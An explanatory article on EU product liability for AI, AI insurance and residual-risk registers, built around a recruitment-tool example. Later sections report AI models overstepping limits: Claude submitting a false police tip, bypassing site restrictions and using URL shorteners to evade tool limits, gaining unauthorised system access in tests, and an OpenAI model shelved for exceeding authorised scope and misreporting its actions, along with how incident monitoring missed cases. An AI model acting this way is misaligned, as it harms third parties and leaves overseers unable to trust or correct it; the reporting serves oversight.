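- **Disclosure.** Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to hand over relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.
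- **Typical damage.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The provider can try to rebut each presumption. According to the European Union recitals, a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

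The presumption about safety rules connects liability to the AI Act. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. If a surgical robot lacked them and injured a patient, the court would presume that the robot was defective unless the provider showed otherwise. But the AI Act's logging requirement for medical devices has been postponed to August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to show a breach of another safety law to benefit from the presumption.

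### How little compliance protects the provider

Following every safety rule creates no presumption in the provider's favour, although breaking one creates a presumption against it. Courts take safety requirements into account, but they can still find that a compliant product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only when a legal requirement itself caused the defect. For example, if a law required carmakers to delay automatic braking by one second, a carmaker could use this defence after a crash that the delay caused.

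Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a provider cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. It can escape liability if the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

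A provider has a better chance with the "development risk" defence, which requires it to prove that the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect. If a driverless car mistook an oddly shaped trailer for a bridge, the carmaker might argue that nobody could have predicted the error, while the victim might reply that more simulation would have exposed it. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the cost.

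Countries are allowed to exclude this defence. Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps the defence for most products, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national plans by the law firm Reed Smith. Two people injured by the same model of car could therefore get different results in the two countries.

### How a Florida jury divided the bill

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached down for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

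EU law would divide the damages differently. If a court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, because the Directive does not allow a reduction when someone else, such as the driver, also contributed. The recitals treat a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable, so the driver's distraction would not automatically excuse the design. However, the Directive provides only for compensation, so an award under it would not have included the $200 million.

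### National laws are late

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since passed a new product liability law, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Parliament had scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

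A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules. National courts must interpret those rules in line with the Directive where they can, but cannot rewrite them.

### Which law covers which harm

The Directive leaves other legal claims intact, such as negligence, which is a claim that someone caused damage through carelessness. The details of negligence law vary between countries. The table shows the main routes to compensation in the EU.

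| Harm | Main legal route | What the victim must show | Why the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or psychological injury | Product liability against the provider, or negligence against the deployer | A defect, or carelessness, that caused the injury | The system was as safe as people could expect, and nobody was careless |
| Damage to private property or data | Product liability | A defect that caused the damage | The victim could restore the data for free |
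| Damage to business property or data | Contract or negligence | A broken promise or carelessness | The contract limits liability |
| Discrimination | Equality law, usually against the employer or lender | Facts that suggest discrimination, after which the other side must disprove it | The applicant cannot see how the system treated others |
| Privacy loss | Data protection law | A breach of the GDPR that caused damage | The victim never learns of the leak, or the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit |
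| Manipulative selling | Consumer law | An unfair commercial practice | Each customer loses too little to sue |
| A loan refused because of a wrong prediction | Often none | Possibly that the lender used inaccurate data | The data were accurate and the lender did not discriminate |

The last row describes a person who has suffered a real loss but may have no legal claim, such as a loan applicant who was refused but would have repaid. The applicant's loss is purely financial, so the Directive does not cover it. Lenders generally have no duty to lend, and equality law helps only if the refusal is linked to a protected characteristic. The applicant may be entitled to an explanation but not to compensation.

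Other victims have claims that are not worth pursuing. The court awarded €400 in *Bindl v Commission*. Someone with an even chance of winning that sum would gain €200 on average, so legal costs of €1,000 that they might not recover would deter them. Group actions can spread those costs, but somebody still has to discover the harm and identify the people affected.

Firms also have less incentive to prevent harm when they don't compensate the victims. Suppose a system causes €1 million of harm a year, and a €200,000 safeguard would prevent half of it. If victims recovered all their losses from the firm, the safeguard would save the firm €500,000. If they recovered only 5%, it would save the firm €25,000, and the firm would lose money by buying it, even though the safeguard would prevent €500,000 of harm.

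### The law that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people sue careless providers and deployers under national law, including for discrimination, by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

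The European Parliament is divided over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to damages.

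Harm during testing is another gap in liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible before a system's commercial release. For example, Stanciuc recounts that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. The Product Liability Directive probably does not cover an unreleased model, because it exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

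### What makes a risk insurable

A firm that may have to pay damages can buy insurance. The insurer collects premiums from many firms and pays the few that suffer a loss. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a €1 million loss in a given year. On average there are ten losses a year, costing €10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2 per cent. An insurer that charges each firm €13,000 and keeps €7 million in reserve can pay 20 claims, which is enough in almost any year.

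*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, based on earlier work on other risks. It applies them to several AI problems, including hallucinations (false statements by a model), bias, and the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many firms build their products on.

| Condition | False statements | Bias | Failure of a shared foundation model |
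|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate their probability and severity | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Met | Not met |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| The customer does not cause the loss deliberately | Met | Met | Met |

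The first column looks too optimistic. Leung and colleagues reason that false statements are often independent across deployments, but they also note that an update to a shared model could make it produce false statements for every firm at once. An insurer whose customers all use that model would then face the problem in the last column.

### When one model fails thousands of firms

Suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone at once. One cause can then produce many failures, as it can when several safeguards share a weakness. Each firm's risk and the average yearly cost of €10 million are the same as before. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other, which is 77 years' worth of premiums.

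Selling more policies would make the bill larger. If n policies each have a loss with variance s², and every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average loss per policy is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. In the example with independent losses, ρ is zero and the average loss of €10,000 per policy has a standard deviation of about €3,100. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation would be about €22,500, and selling a million policies would reduce it only to about €22,200.

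*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that three companies' foundation models already account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Insurers can handle some simultaneous losses, such as those from hurricanes, because they can measure a storm's strength. Leung and colleagues point out that there is no comparable measure for a model failure.

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with the problem. Some AI companies already promise to cover certain claims against their customers, mainly over copyright, but will not accept open-ended liability. Customers can also keep a second model in reserve, though this helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Firms in one industry could form a mutual insurer, and insurers could pool their largest losses. Investors could share the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose them money if a defined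 disaster occurs, but nobody has agreed how to define an AI disaster. The last option is a government guarantee, which Leung and colleagues think governments are unlikely to offer before a major loss.

No policy that Trout and colleagues studied yet covers losses that hit many insurers' customers at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for as long as those losses remain uninsurable. The exclusion protects the insurer, but the deployer still owes its victims compensation. If thousands of deployers face claims at the same time, some may go bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

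### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Many insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" coverage, and it can lead to disputes. Suppose criminals use a fake video of a company's director to trick an employee into transferring money. A policy for deepfakes may pay for responding to the fraud, but whether the stolen money is covered depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

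Leung and colleagues mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, as they stood in May 2026. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant or too little evidence | 969 | – |

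Leung and colleagues call their 52.7 per cent figure an upper bound because they relied heavily on public marketing material, and the contracts may be narrower. The study counted a threat as covered if, for instance, a product page named it. The figure also depends on which items they selected, since 14 of the 26 were AI-specific products and only six were exclusions. A small start-up's policy counts as much as one sold to thousands of firms, and many of the threats overlap, so the figure does not estimate the share of AI claims that insurers would pay.

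Coverage also does not closely match how often each problem occurs. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper that matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may attract less publicity than fraud, so the absence of public incidents does not show that drift causes no losses.

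Insurance exclusions for AI spread in 2026. Verisk, a US company that writes standard wording for insurers, issued optional forms that took effect on 1 January. They let insurers exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, which many businesses rely on when they injure someone or damage property. Leung and colleagues counted only three of the 55 threats as clearly excluded by Verisk's published wording, but warn that it could exclude many more in practice. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, for policies such as those that protect directors, excluded 39. Insurers of architects and engineers have also begun excluding AI-generated designs and specifications.

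Meanwhile, a smaller group of insurers sells policies written for AI:

| Insurer or agency | What the policy pays for | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A provider's guarantee to customers that its model will perform as promised | Sold since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents | Launched in April 2025, with a limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | False statements, copyright infringement and data leaks by AI agents | Up to $50 million, linked to an audit |
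| HSB | AI liability of small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes | Announced in December 2025 |
| Apollo | Liability for autonomous systems | Includes a programme for Uber |

Only some of these policies protect the public. A liability policy can compensate an injured person when a small provider could not afford to. A deepfake policy pays the firm's own costs, and Munich Re's product compensates customers for poor performance but does not cover injuries to bystanders.

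### Whether insurance makes AI safer

Trout and colleagues argue that insurance can prevent harm as well as pay for it, because insurers lose money when their customers have accidents. An insurer can test a system before covering it, charge customers less if they have better safeguards, and share lessons from past claims. They point out that US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. They also say a project that pooled malpractice claims helped reduce deaths in medicine.

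The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if firms accept this argument. The precedents are real, but those insurers also funded research and set standards, so their success doesn't show that selling a policy is enough. AI also changes faster than wiring did. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones.

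The main objection is that an insured firm has less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a €200,000 safeguard would prevent €500,000 of harm a year. If every victim recovers their loss, an uninsured firm gains by buying the safeguard.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the firm | Does buying it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium of €1.2 million | Nothing | No |
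| The firm pays the first fifth of each claim | €100,000 | No |
| Full cover, with the premium halved for firms that have the safeguard | €600,000 | Yes |

Insurance can therefore weaken or strengthen the incentive, depending on whether insurers can recognise and reward good safeguards. Surveys that Trout and colleagues cite give reason to doubt that they can do this yet. Nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their customers' AI risk management adequate, but only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

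Claims data could eventually show whether insured firms cause less harm than similar uninsured ones. When Leung and colleagues looked at AI-specific insurance products, none had a detailed public loss record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years.

Even a skilled insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the harms that lead to claims. If a recruitment tool rejects people because they have foreign diplomas and none of them finds out why, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the employer's premium.

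## How a firm should manage what remains

Insurers have little reason to prevent harms that never lead to claims, so a firm has to find and count those harms itself. It can record them in a risk register, a list of the harms its system may still cause and what the firm has decided about each. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the remaining harms by who bears them.
2. Estimate each one, with its uncertainty.
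3. Choose whether to redesign the system, restrict its use, compensate people, insure, accept the risk or withdraw the system.
4. Name the person who accepts what is left.
5. Tell deployers and affected people.
6. Monitor the system in use.
7. Stop if it crosses a limit that the firm set before release.

Gasiola and colleagues note that the EU has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. A firm should therefore write down its own method before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever method makes the system look safest.

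### Who bears the harm

The recruitment tool from earlier screens 100,000 applicants a year, and 2,700 wrongful rejections remain after review and appeals. That total is a poor entry in the risk register because it doesn't show who was wrongly rejected.

A firm can look for remaining risks by going through the system stage by stage, asking at each one what could go wrong and who would suffer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for developers. They divide AI recruitment into five stages: extracting information from CVs, converting it into numbers, scoring applicants, drawing up a shortlist, and having a person make the final decision. The misread foreign diplomas, for example, are an error at the first stage.

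The list should include people who have no dealings with the firm, as well as the firm's own reviewers, who may take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

### Counting errors that nobody reports

The employer's records don't show which rejections were wrong, but experienced recruiters can re-examine a random sample. They should work from the original CVs and diplomas, because the tool's summaries would repeat its mistakes.

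Suppose the employer rejects 80,000 applicants a year, and the recruiters find 34 wrongful rejections in a sample of 1,000. That suggests about 2,700 wrongful rejections a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2,000 to 3,800. If 28 of the 34 have foreign qualifications, most of the harm falls on the 10,000 applicants with such qualifications.

| Who bears the harm | Harm | Estimate per year | Basis |
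|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 applicants with foreign qualifications | Lost chance of a job | 2,250 (1,600 to 3,200) | Sample of 1,000 rejections |
| 90,000 other applicants | Lost chance of a job | 450 (200 to 1,000) | Same sample |
| Any applicant | A stranger sees their CV | 0 to 30 | No leaks in 10,000 tests |
| Reviewers | Blame for errors they could not catch | Unknown | Nobody has looked |

The third row uses the 3/n rule. "Unknown" is a legitimate entry, because it warns whoever accepts the risk that nobody has measured it.

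### Six ways to respond

| Choice | For the recruitment tool | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Repair the part that reads diplomas | Errors that the repair misses or introduces |
| Restrict | Let only staff reject people with foreign qualifications | Mistakes by staff |
| Compensate | Offer wrongly rejected applicants another interview | The losses of everyone the firm fails to identify |
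| Insure | Buy cover for discrimination claims | All of it, though someone else pays some of the bill |
| Accept | Keep using the tool as it is | All of it |
| Withdraw | Return to human screening | The errors recruiters made before |

A firm can combine these choices. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to try to eliminate or reduce risks through design first, but the firm still needs a test of what remaining risk is acceptable, such as whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Withdrawing a system also leaves residual risk. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased.

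### What €300 per rejection helps decide

The employer is considering a second review of rejections. It would cost €180,000 a year and prevent 600 wrongful rejections, or €300 each. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Whether that is good value depends on what a wrongful rejection costs the applicant. If one interview in ten leads to a job, and the job is worth €10,000 more to the applicant than their next-best option, the average loss is €1,000. The review would then save wrongly rejected applicants €600,000. Some of that gain comes at the expense of whoever would otherwise have got the job, so the benefit to society is smaller.

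The estimate of 600 is uncertain too. If it comes from a trial in which reviewers caught 20 of 90 planted errors, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to 860, at a cost of €450 to €210 each. Even €450 is well below €1,000, so a more precise trial would probably not change the decision.

Part of the spending can also be wasteful even when the average cost per error prevented is acceptable. Suppose the employer could prevent 400 of the 600 errors for €60,000 by reviewing only the applicants closest to the cut-off. The remaining €120,000 would then prevent 200 errors at €600 each, which is twice the average but may still be worth paying.

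### Why the figure cannot settle the matter

The second reviewers would work from the same summaries as the first. They would catch 400 of the 450 errors affecting other applicants, but only 200 of the 2,250 affecting people with foreign qualifications. The firm could instead restrict the tool, so that staff read the original diplomas and decide all 10,000 cases in that group.

| | No change | Second review | Staff decide on foreign qualifications |
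|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | – | €180,000 | €1.1 million |
| Wrongful rejections prevented | – | 600 | 2,200 |
| Cost per rejection prevented | – | €300 | €500 |
| Remaining, foreign qualifications | 2,250 (22.5%) | 2,050 (20.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Remaining, other applicants | 450 (0.5%) | 50 (0.06%) | 450 (0.5%) |
| Remaining in total | 2,700 | 2,100 | 500 |

The second review is cheaper per error, but two-thirds of the people it helps belong to the group already at low risk. Applicants with foreign qualifications are 45 times as likely as others to be wrongly rejected before the review and about 370 times as likely after it.

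If most of them belong to ethnic minorities, this is probably indirect discrimination, which in EU law means an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Misreading diplomas serves no such aim, and the EU's Court of Justice does not accept higher costs alone as a justification. The employer therefore has to deal with the disparity first, and can use the €300 figure only to choose among lawful options.

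If the firm restricts the tool and then reconsiders the second review, it must redo the calculation. With only 500 errors left to find, the review would prevent about 400, at €450 each.

### A name next to the risk

One person should accept the remaining risk in writing, because if a committee signs, each member can assume that another has checked the numbers. That person needs the authority to delay or stop the system and should not earn a bonus for releasing it. The statement they sign should be specific, for example that they accept about 500 wrongful rejections a year, at the same rate in both groups, until a review in 12 months. A manager who would readily sign off "moderate residual risk" may hesitate to accept 500 wrongful rejections.

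In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to accept the risk of releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the scope users had authorised and the other of reporting what it had done.

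Overstepping instructions is more harmful when a model also misreports its actions, because the user may not know there is anything to undo. If the model reports accurately, the user can often undo the damage. A model with both weaknesses could still pass a release rule based on an average of many test scores, because good results elsewhere would offset them.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for that decision. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over safety. It is much weaker evidence that companies' own standards are strict enough, since the firm that set the standard also judged whether the model met it. Publishing the standard before testing would at least let outsiders check that the firm had not changed it.

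### What deployers and applicants need to know

From December 2027, Article 13 will require providers of recruitment tools to supply instructions that state the tool's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the tool's performance for specific groups.

An instruction is useful if the deployer can act on it. For example, the instructions for a hiring tool could say, "The tool may record a foreign degree as no degree, so have a person read the diploma before rejecting the applicant." This identifies the error, the people at risk and the remedy, whereas "Accuracy may vary between applicants" is too vague for an employer to act on.

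Providers may not have this information themselves. Many build their tools on another company's general-purpose model, and Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the finished tool is still responsible for its compliance, even if the model's developer withholds technical details. The employer then lacks those details too and may struggle to oversee the tool. An employer that asks for error rates by group and gets no answer should enter "unknown" in its register and test the tool on its own applicants.

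The Act will also require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. It does not require employers to publish the number of wrongful rejections. If an employer chooses to tell applicants about the problem with foreign diplomas, they can protect themselves, for example by attaching an official translation.

### Limits that trigger a stop

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from deployers. One employer might dismiss a few misread diplomas as isolated errors, while a provider with data from 50 customers could recognise a pattern.

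The firm should set a limit before release, when it has less to lose by being strict, and act if monitoring shows that the limit has been exceeded. Suppose the employer has restricted the tool and expects 500 wrongful rejections among 80,000, or about six in every 1,000. Each quarter it re-examines a random sample, and it stops using the tool if errors exceed the limit.

| Rejections re-examined each quarter | Stop if errors reach | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled |
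|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 3% | 59% |
| 4,000 | 36 | 2% | 98% |

With the smaller sample, the employer would miss a doubling about two times in five. It would have another chance three months later, but by then more applicants would have lost out.

For more serious harms, a single event should be enough to stop the tool. The employer might stop it after one leak of applicants' health data, or as soon as there is credible evidence of unlawful discrimination. The employer also needs a fallback, such as enough recruiters to screen applications by hand, or managers will be tempted to ignore the limit. In some cases the law sets the limit. A deployer that has reason to believe a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

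### Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

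*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The notification came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. Faster reporting could have saved at most nine days, so the larger weakness was in monitoring. The safeguard that limited the harm belonged to the police, who had not agreed to take part in the test. A register that listed only Anthropic's customers would have left out both the police and the victim's family.

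The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

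Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It judged that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for a tip that nobody acted on, but the judgment covers only the cases Anthropic found.

Anthropic's response combined two of the six choices. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which is a redesign. It has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This restriction protects outside websites during those evaluations even if the new training fails, but it makes the tests less realistic.

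### How much monitoring misses

An earlier Anthropic investigation gives some idea of how a search can miss incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. The company noticed them in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

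It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search would catch nearly all such cases. A search that caught only 47 per cent of them would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Its designers also knew what those four looked like, so the search may be less likely to find incidents that look different.

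### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 9 leaves property out of the risk analysis, so a provider may have to report property damage it was never required to anticipate.

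The general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that took 72 days to notice a serious incident and nine more to report it could meet the general deadline. (The false tip would probably not have counted as a serious incident.) A firm that wants to limit harm should set its own target for how quickly it detects problems.

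Evidence that the recruitment tool unlawfully rejects members of an ethnic minority might also count as a reportable incident, because equality law protects a fundamental right. A single mistaken rejection would not normally qualify.

### Complaints that lead to corrections

The affected person can spot some errors more easily than any monitor can. An applicant, for example, knows whether they have a degree. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and to contest certain fully automated decisions. Under the AI Act, people can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask a deployer to explain the system's role in some decisions. But the Act does not generally require private employers to run their own appeals process.

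The rejection email should link to the complaints process, and the person who handles the complaint should see the original documents, have the power to reinstate the applicant and decide before the job is filled. The firm can send test complaints to check that they arrive. New York's auditors ran a similar test and found that most of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

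A firm should also search for similar cases after each successful complaint, because other people affected by the same error may not know how to complain. If one applicant proves that the tool missed her Brazilian diploma, the employer can check every other applicant who has one.

### How a register can mislead

Many firms rate probability and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two and colour the result green, amber or red. The colours are easy to read but can hide most of what the person accepting the risk needs to know.

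Suppose a firm gives a probability rating of 2 to anything that affects fewer than 5 per cent of people. Before any changes, the recruitment tool wrongly rejects 2.7 per cent of all applicants. With a severity rating of 3, this risk scores 6 (2 × 3) and is rated green. Among people with foreign qualifications, the rate is 22.5 per cent, which might earn a probability rating of 4 and a score of 12. That would be an amber warning, which the firm would miss if it scored only the average across all applicants.

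Colour ratings hide uncertainty in the same way. A tool that has leaked no CVs in 100 tests and one that has leaked none in 10,000 would both be rated green for leaks. By the 3/n rule, the first could still expose up to 3,000 of 100,000 applicants, and the second up to 30. Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings also distorts the result, because the ratings are only ranks. For example, a rare death (1 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent annoyance (5 × 1).

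Some registers list only the firm's own losses. If missing a good candidate costs the employer €100, the second review would save the employer €60,000 but cost €180,000, so the employer would reject it. Including the applicants' €600,000 would justify the review. The firm can check its register by asking whether each entry describes harm to a person or harm to the company, such as a fine or bad publicity.

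People can also stop looking for problems once a system has a certificate. Punzi and colleagues describe compliance with the AI Act's technical requirements as "only a first level of conformity", because a firm also needs procedures suited to its sector. For recruitment tools, the provider generally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an employer that asks for proof of compliance may receive the provider's own declaration. Even an independent certificate would cover only the system as the assessor saw it, and could not show how the system treats a particular employer's applicants.

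### Whether it is safer not to write it down

A company lawyer might object that a court may order the firm to hand over its register in a lawsuit. A page recording that the firm expected 2,250 wrongful rejections of people with foreign qualifications would then help the claimant.

The false police tip suggests that the worry is reasonable. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, which led to headlines about furious police. A company that had never searched its records would probably have avoided the embarrassment.

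Article 9, however, requires providers of high-risk systems to document their risk management, so they cannot lawfully go without a record. Ignorance is also a poor defence in product liability cases. A court can presume a defect if the firm withholds evidence, and the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have known. Even if the firm has no register, its emails and test results may reveal what it knew. Putting the analysis in confidential legal advice offers limited protection, since the confidentiality generally covers the advice but not the underlying facts.

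The most damaging record is one that shows the firm knew of a harm and did nothing. The US aviation regulator's estimate that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes looks so bad because the planes kept flying. A firm can reduce its exposure by recording what it did about each harm, which alternatives it rejected and why. If it left 2,250 people at a disadvantage because fixing the problem cost too much, the legal risk comes from that decision, and the firm would do better to change the decision than to delete the record of it.
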